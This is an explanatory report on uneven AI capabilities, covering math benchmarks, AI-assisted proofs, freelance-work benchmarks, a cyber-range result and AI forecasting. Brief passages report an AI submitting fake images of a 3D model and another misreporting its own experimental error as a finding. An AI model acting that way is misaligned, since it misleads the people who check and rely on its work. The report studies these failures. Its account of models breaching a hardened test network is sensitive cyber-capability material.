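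The 62.7% score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the 99.9% score better shows what Astra can do in these puzzles when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning is a general aid that could help with many long tasks. If the software had contained the puzzles' rules, the higher score would have been much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

Poor elicitation can also make it look as if only one model has an ability. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and another version of GPT-5.4 also solved it after evaluators began using a general scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work.

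An evaluator who gives a model enough hints ends up measuring their own ability rather than the model's. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore put similar effort into eliciting each one's abilities, and record how much help each needed. A developer that spends a month drawing out what its new model can do, and an afternoon on the old one, will overstate the advance.

### GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath

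OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier. A leak at OpenAI would be a poor explanation for progress on this test as a whole, because Anthropic's models have also done well. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Opus 5 scored 73.2%, according to a table reproduced by Vellum, a software company. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems, which had no published answers to memorise.

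Astra is therefore very good at mathematics in general, not just at this benchmark. The evidence about its other abilities is mixed. According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in OpenAI's own launch tables, it was fourth on another broad index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. Vellum lists it at 67.0 on an index of coding agents, slightly below Fable 5 at 68.1.

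Measuring an advance, though, requires comparing a model with its predecessor rather than its rivals. A model could improve at everything and still come fourth because its competitors were already ahead. Astra scored 63.9% on a set of database-migration tasks, against 42.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also improved on the visual benchmarks described earlier, but much less at counting than at following lines.

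These gains make Astra look like a broad but very uneven advance. An evaluator couldn't have worked this out from the 97.6% alone, because a model could have had the same mathematics score without improving in vision. An evaluator also can't conclude that better mathematics caused the other improvements, because OpenAI says it combined advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and several of these could have contributed. With only 2.4 percentage points left to gain, Tier 4 will be of little use for measuring the next advance.

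### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs.

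Some of the usual doubts don't apply here. The proof couldn't have been leaked because it didn't exist yet, and the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the final one is correct. The problem also wasn't picked as a showcase afterwards, because mathematicians had singled it out long before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called its solution the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

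Human guidance does matter for judging what Claude could do alone. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in an easier mathematical setting, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and Claude can achieve together, with important ideas from both.

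An earlier attempt had much less guidance. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an employee, Jared Sumner, had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sumner is not a mathematician and, according to MindStudio, mostly sent encouragement. Claude's first 650 ideas failed, and it didn't find a proof. But it did show that at least 67.2% of the relevant points lie where Riemann predicted, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians could previously prove. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the original request.

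The two attempts took place months apart and weren't a controlled experiment, so comparing them doesn't establish that Alpöge's guidance made the difference. The August result is better evidence of what Claude can do in mathematics without expert direction, although the November result is much more important to the field.

Other successes suggest that the advance covers a wide range of mathematics. Williams says that in May OpenAI's models resolved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, in September they solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and in October the company released together 706 significant results they had produced. A system built for one kind of problem would be very unlikely to produce all of these.

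What this implies for tasks outside mathematics is much less certain. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams thinks AI may be close to superintelligence, but that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

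Programs can check every step of a proof, but nobody can test thousands of wedding seating arrangements on real guests. The proof could therefore reflect either a broad advance or one concentrated on work that programs can check. It should greatly raise an evaluator's estimate of AI's mathematical ability, and raise the estimate for unrelated work much less.

Even within this project, success at finding a proof that a computer accepts didn't fully carry over to explaining it to mathematicians. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Some of that length may be unavoidable for so large a proof.

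### The enzyme that resembles CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats sat beside the gene for a known enzyme. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. As of mid-October, nobody knew what the new system does or had shown that it edits anything.

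*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one research brief, to find new systems of this enzyme type in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions ran without human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 possible partners and sent 19 reports to people for review.

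An agent found the pattern during a side investigation. While reading raw DNA, it noticed the repeats, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. This is good evidence that the agents could pursue an unexpected lead. To judge how reliable they are, an evaluator would need to know how many of the other 18 reports held up, just as the protein campaign's best target has to be judged alongside its failures.

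Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied the same patterns for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the work probably involved much more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) also quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who thinks AI systems do "grunt work" well under expert direction. Finkelstein pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up two-thirds of the paper's six authors.

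The hours without human input don't settle this disagreement, because experts could have shaped the search through the brief, the choice of database or Claude's earlier training in biology. They also decided which report to follow up in the laboratory. Publishing the exact brief and the agents' full records would help settle it. A better test would be to have people without biological training write the brief for a new search, then ask independent biologists to judge all the reports without knowing who had directed the work.

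Mestre's objection also raises the possibility of a leak, because he had kept unpublished analyses and drafts in a private Claude account. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't show that it did. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from his conversations. Outsiders can't yet compare his unpublished work with Anthropic's.

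Some biologists also object that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Working out what the cluster does takes hypotheses and experiments, and human scientists did the laboratory work in this case. The find is therefore much better evidence that the AI can search and recognise patterns than that it can carry a biological investigation through to an explanation.

If Mestre's findings match and nothing leaked, the overlap would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first but strengthen the case for Claude's ability. In less than a day, the agents would have picked out a pattern that a specialist had independently thought worth studying for a doctorate.

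## When do strengths matter most, and when do weaknesses?

One strong ability can be enough for a discovery or for serious harm, but the weakest necessary ability limits a system that has to complete a whole job or research project. A model that counts badly can still be useful to a mathematician who needs a proof, but a warehouse can't trust it to take over stock checks.

### The O-ring and weak-link models

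The economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model in 1993, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A job consists of n tasks, each with a quality q between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the output is the product of all the qualities:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The invoice assistant described earlier followed this rule, so its weak clicking spoiled most of its jobs. Under the same rule, improving one task adds more when the other tasks already go well. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and the quality of one rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the other nine are at 0.95, output rises by 0.1 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.063. If they are at 0.7, it rises by only about 0.004. The same advance in an AI model could therefore raise output a lot in one occupation and very little in another.

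Weak-link models deal with how much of each thing people produce, rather than how often something fails. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* traces the idea to the economist William Baumol in the 1960s. Its example is an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes the writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because people still need buildings and more think-pieces can't replace them.

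A standard formula gives almost exactly that answer. Let x₁ and x₂ be the output of two equally important kinds of work, each starting at 1:

total = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ x₁ + 0.5 ÷ x₂)

With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 1, the formula, which has the same form as Amdahl's law, gives a total of 1.98. Other assumptions about how the two outputs combine give very different totals.

| How the two outputs combine | Total after one improves 100-fold |
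|---|---|
| The smaller one sets the limit | 1 |
| Each is a poor substitute for the other, as in the formula | 1.98 |
| Each is a perfect substitute for the other | 50.5 |
| Only the larger one counts | 100 |

The last row describes the search for a proof fairly well, where one brilliant idea makes up for any number of useless ones, but it describes an economy badly.

The Gradient also applies the weak-link argument to research, drawing on work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In its example, if AI summarises the papers scientists need, somebody still has to move fluids between test tubes before anyone can write the next paper. The essay cites the economist Matt Clancy, who argues that growth doesn't accelerate at all unless every step is automated. Partial automation can still bring a single large gain. If each of the two steps takes up half the time,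 removing one doubles the pace of research, but the pace doesn't keep rising after that.

Many of the essay's doubts about AI's technical progress are out of date, but this argument still applies because it depends only on one essential step staying slow.

### Professional tasks and complete projects

Two tests of AI on paid work, both published in October 2025, produced very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. It found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent finished 2.5% of them to a professional standard.

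The freelance benchmark has 240 real projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio and web applications. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must return the finished product. Human reviewers compare the agent's version with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

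Completeness probably explains much of the gap between the two benchmarks. A freelance project counts as a success only if the whole product is acceptable, so a model that does nearly as well as an expert on average can still fail most projects. The benchmarks also differ in subject, since the freelance projects include a lot of visual design, where models are weak.

Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, added three models, all of which scored higher than every earlier model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, gives the scores.

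| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would still have been 14.6%. It also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

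Some of the improvement since October comes from a capability overhang: better software around the models let them use capability they already had. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a loop in which a second agent reviews the first agent's work as a demanding client would, and the first then revises it.

The O-ring model suggests why such scores can start very low and then climb steeply. Suppose every project has ten equally hard parts, and success at one doesn't affect the others. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time completes about 2.5% of projects. At 83% per part, it completes about 16%, more than six times as many. It would need almost 98% per part to complete 80% of projects.

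新智元 notes that programming tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but that this pattern did not hold for these projects. This makes sense if failure depends on whether a project needs something the agent is bad at, because a short project with one step the agent can't do would then be harder for it than a long project without such a step.

Checking an AI's work can require the same abilities that AI is weak in. AI reviewers tested by the Center for AI Safety overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model in the right program.

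Epoch AI found a similar difference between partial and complete success when it tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

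In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the analysis would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest of it was.

### Dividing the work differently

The O-ring argument is weaker if employers can give AI only the tasks it does well. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an online essay, applies the same multiplication to this case. If an employer can separate the tasks cheaply, each task goes to the person or the AI, whichever does it better, and the output is the product of the resulting qualities.

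For example, an AI might be superb at researching and drafting a report but terrible at checking it, and the report needs all three.

| Who does the work | Research | Draft | Check | Whole report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| AI alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AI researches and drafts, person checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| AI researches, person drafts and checks | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

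As with the invoice assistant, an employer who tested the AI alone would miss the best arrangement. In the fourth row, nobody can check the report properly without having drafted it, so the employer has to assign the two tasks together and some of the AI's strength goes to waste.

*On Jaggedness* adds that the way work is divided into jobs today suits human workers. Employers have a reason to change those divisions, and could also create new kinds of work made up entirely of tasks that AI does well. If they do, AI could change the economy a great deal before its weakest abilities reach human level, and the 16.1% would understate its present value to a freelancer who uses it for parts of a project.

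There is already some evidence of this. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in a single try. Epoch has partly automated that task.

Dividing work between people and an AI creates extra work that the multiplication leaves out. Someone has to explain the task, check the result and fix it, and has to know beforehand which tasks the AI does well. The consultants in the GPT-4 experiment described earlier didn't know this, and their recommendations got worse. *On Jaggedness* suggests that an AI able to predict its own failures could hand the tasks it would fail at to people, which would make that ability unusually valuable.

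### Which step holds back AI research?

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which involves many steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) lists designing improvements, writing tests, building infrastructure, catching bugs and adding successful ideas to the main model. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

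The company published success rates in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They are estimates of how often coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
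| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work, which the overall rates don't show. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures could overstate or understate the agents' own improvement. For example, if agents consistently succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, their overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% when monitoring grows from 5% to 43% of the tasks they receive. By contrast, OpenAI said in September that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer work, and harder assignments would hide some of the agents' progress.

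Human help also still matters on the longer tasks. According to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one intervention. A lab that required agents to work alone would have lost many of those successes.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model already beats human experts at one important part of research judgement: deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. Judgement may therefore not be the weakest step, although OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

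Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for training a model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for everyone, so a model's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. They also recruited 24 experts to work in this way, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

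Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a given score ÷ computing time the model needs for the same score

If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours on one chip and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has improved more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

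TasteVal supplies the problem and, in its normal form, a clear score to aim for, but researchers at AI companies often have to find both themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be confident about the drop. They also noticed that, unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck.

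None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either. The problems apparently reward skilful combination of known methods, so they can't establish whether models are worse than people at inventing new ones.

Given these two sets of results, it is risky to assume that AI is weakest at the steps people find most demanding. Models do well at designing experiments, which people regard as a mark of expertise, but agents fail at most of the serving code, which sounds like ordinary engineering. Choosing a worthwhile problem may be the hardest step to automate, but neither source measures it.

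Partial automation can still speed up research. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a testing organisation, found Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading only about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. If the only gain were that people no longer had to do that 26%, they would work at most 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The larger figure suggests that Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or that researchers now attempt work they would previously have skipped. However, METR had no controlled comparison, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones.

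### When one success is enough

Hundreds of failures do little harm when one success settles the question and checking is easy, as with Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. When checking is difficult, it becomes the step that limits progress. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts in its October collection of mathematical results the day after releasing it, and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined an argument and work that relied on it. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer could check. Most sciences have no comparable way to check results, so a model that produces a thousand plausible drug candidates may only add to the backlog of laboratory tests.

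Scientists also use AI more for some tasks than for others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Faster reading does little for a biologist whose cells take three weeks to grow, but it can matter a great deal if it turns up an overlooked paper that solves a problem.

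### Why an average can hide a dangerous ability

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to be good only at the harmful task, and an average score can hide that ability. Suppose a test covers ten abilities, and a model scores 50% on nine of them and 10% on hacking, for an average of 46%. If its successor scores 100% on hacking and the same as before on the rest, the average rises to 55%. A model that had gained nine points on every ability would have the same average but would score 19% on hacking.

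The UK's AI Security Institute reported a jump of this kind in December 2026. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far, a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

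GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

An attack is a chain of steps, and one failed step can stop it, so the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra had no weakness bad enough to break the chain on this network. The chain was easier to complete because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly cautions that the test doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Still, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test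 in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The models' weaknesses in other areas offer little protection. GPT-6 Astra is bad at counting objects in pictures, but breaking into this network doesn't seem to have required that skill. Attackers can also divide work, as employers can. If a model is excellent at finding a way in but poor at choosing a victim, a criminal can choose the victim and use the model to find the way in.

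Weaknesses matter more when the harm is accidental. *On Jaggedness* gives the example of a chatbot that worsens one user's psychosis. Thousands of helpful conversations with other people don't undo that damage. Strengths and weaknesses can also be dangerous together, as when a model explains biological weapons well but is bad at recognising why someone is asking.

Judging AI by its worst abilities is the cautious choice when the concern is accidents, but it would give a very late warning of deliberate misuse. By the time a model as uneven as Astra could match a person at counting, its hacking might be far more advanced than anything a human security team had faced.

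## How should forecasters allow for uneven progress?

A single date for "human-level AI" is a poor forecast of when AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack or do a whole job. One strong ability can be enough for the attack, but an AI that is weak at one part of the job may be unable to do all of it. Forecasters have offered such dates since the 1950s, some too early and others too late.

### Seventy years of forecasts

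Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

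Some of this optimism was based on the mistake about chess described earlier. Muehlhauser quotes a history in which the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought.

Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how wrong the AI pioneers were. Simon notoriously wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, which is roughly where robots still fail. A 1970 magazine article attributed to Marvin Minsky the prediction that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years, but he denied making it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult-level machine intelligence was more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected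 it within 20. The early record is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts are always too optimistic.

More recent experts have often erred the other way. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 published AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new, larger group the same questions. Alexander scored both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the years by which the experts thought each milestone was 50% likely. Alexander judged the outcomes, except in the first row, which reflects the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's models had produced by October 2026.

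| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
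| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 experts expected six milestones too early and six too late, so on average they look unbiased. But five of the six milestones that AI reached years early involved language or code, while the overdue ones included folding laundry and three kinds of video game. The forecast for theorems has since turned out to be about 40 years too late. Uneven progress explains these misses well, since the experts were roughly right about the overall pace but wrong about which abilities would advance fastest.

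The forecasts in the 2022 survey did worse. AI soon reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the experts expected. This was partly inevitable, because every date they had given was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, which is clearer evidence of poor forecasting. Well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

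Uneven progress can't explain all of this. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, yet the experts surveyed in 2022 still predicted that milestone for 2027, so many of them didn't know what AI could already do. Alexander suspects that experts name a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and always remaining the same number of years away. The experts also got the order wrong. The correlation between the tasks they expected AI to solve soonest and those it did solve was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so correcting their overall pace would not have made the individual forecasts accurate.

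Their answers about AI as a whole depended heavily on the wording. The 2016 group's median date was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation. The second question followed questions about particular occupations, which may have reminded people of the ones hardest to automate.

### What METR's time horizon measures

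To extrapolate progress, a forecaster needs a scale that doesn't run out as soon as models master a benchmark. METR's time horizon, introduced earlier, uses the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

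chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and is about 0.6 on METR's tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon should then succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 48 minutes.

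The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It also averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people about that long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the horizon could not have predicted which of these groups a new task would fall into.

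### Same growth, different levels

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports these results:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
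| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Computer use was far behind but improving at a similar rate. A horizon 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, or two years at four months per doubling, which is about what METR found. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been one cause, since one benchmark's makers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to them. The invoice assistant described earlier failed for the same reason.

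Self-driving had the more serious problem of slower growth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every twenty months grows by half, so the ratio between them increases more than fivefold each year. Knowing how far an ability trails today doesn't help forecasters tell how fast it is growing.

Before extrapolating a time horizon, forecasters should check that longer tasks are harder for AI. Video length had little to do with difficulty for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also found that o1's success on freelance programming tasks had no significant relation to how much the client paid.

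METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the choice of fields favoured that result. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. The comparison barely covered the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### What happened to the trend in 2026

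On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that day that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

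The choice of trend made most of the difference. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months gives 16 hours after a year, while doubling every 3.6 months gives 50. Cotra had allowed for a faster recent trend, but not by enough. One result at the edge of a forecaster's range is weak evidence about the method, though the forecast missed in the same direction as the 2022 survey.

Measurements of time horizons become less exact as the horizons get longer. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The rate of growth seems more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for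 errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who expected the second gain to take as long as the first would have been too optimistic.

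METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covered work that calls for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single round of such tests can't show how fast models are improving, so it can't settle whether their judgement is two years behind, like computer use, or falling further behind, like self-driving.

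### What the software trend supports elsewhere

A steep trend in software tasks is good evidence that AI will soon handle longer software tasks. It is also some evidence that AI will improve at other work with clear instructions and checkable answers, where METR has found similar growth. It doesn't show how capable AI already is at anything other than software, and for work without clear instructions and checkable answers, a forecaster has to treat the growth rate as uncertain too.

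Suppose an AI can handle a certain kind of office task only if it takes a person no more than two minutes, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will handle tasks of that kind that take eight hours. Those tasks are 240 times longer, which is about eight doublings. This would take under three years if the length doubles every four months, as in software, but about thirteen years if it doubles every twenty months, as in self-driving.

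Even within software, work inside a company differs from a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. According to OpenAI's own figures, given earlier, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon below four hours, while the best models' benchmark horizon was about forty hours.

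Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times professionals who are new to each task, and it thinks they take longer than someone who already knows the project. A job that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an OpenAI researcher two, so a model that completed it would be credited with eight hours on METR's scale and two on OpenAI's. That could explain a factor of four, but hardly one of 33. Most of the rest probably comes from vague instructions, large existing programs and standards that no automatic test captures. The internal figures are the better starting point for a forecast about real work, even though researchers choose what to delegate and the mix of tasks can change.

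### Forecasting one ability at a time

Uneven progress makes it safer to forecast the parts of a job before the whole. For example, a forecaster might want to know whether AI will be able to survey houses for buyers by the end of 2028.

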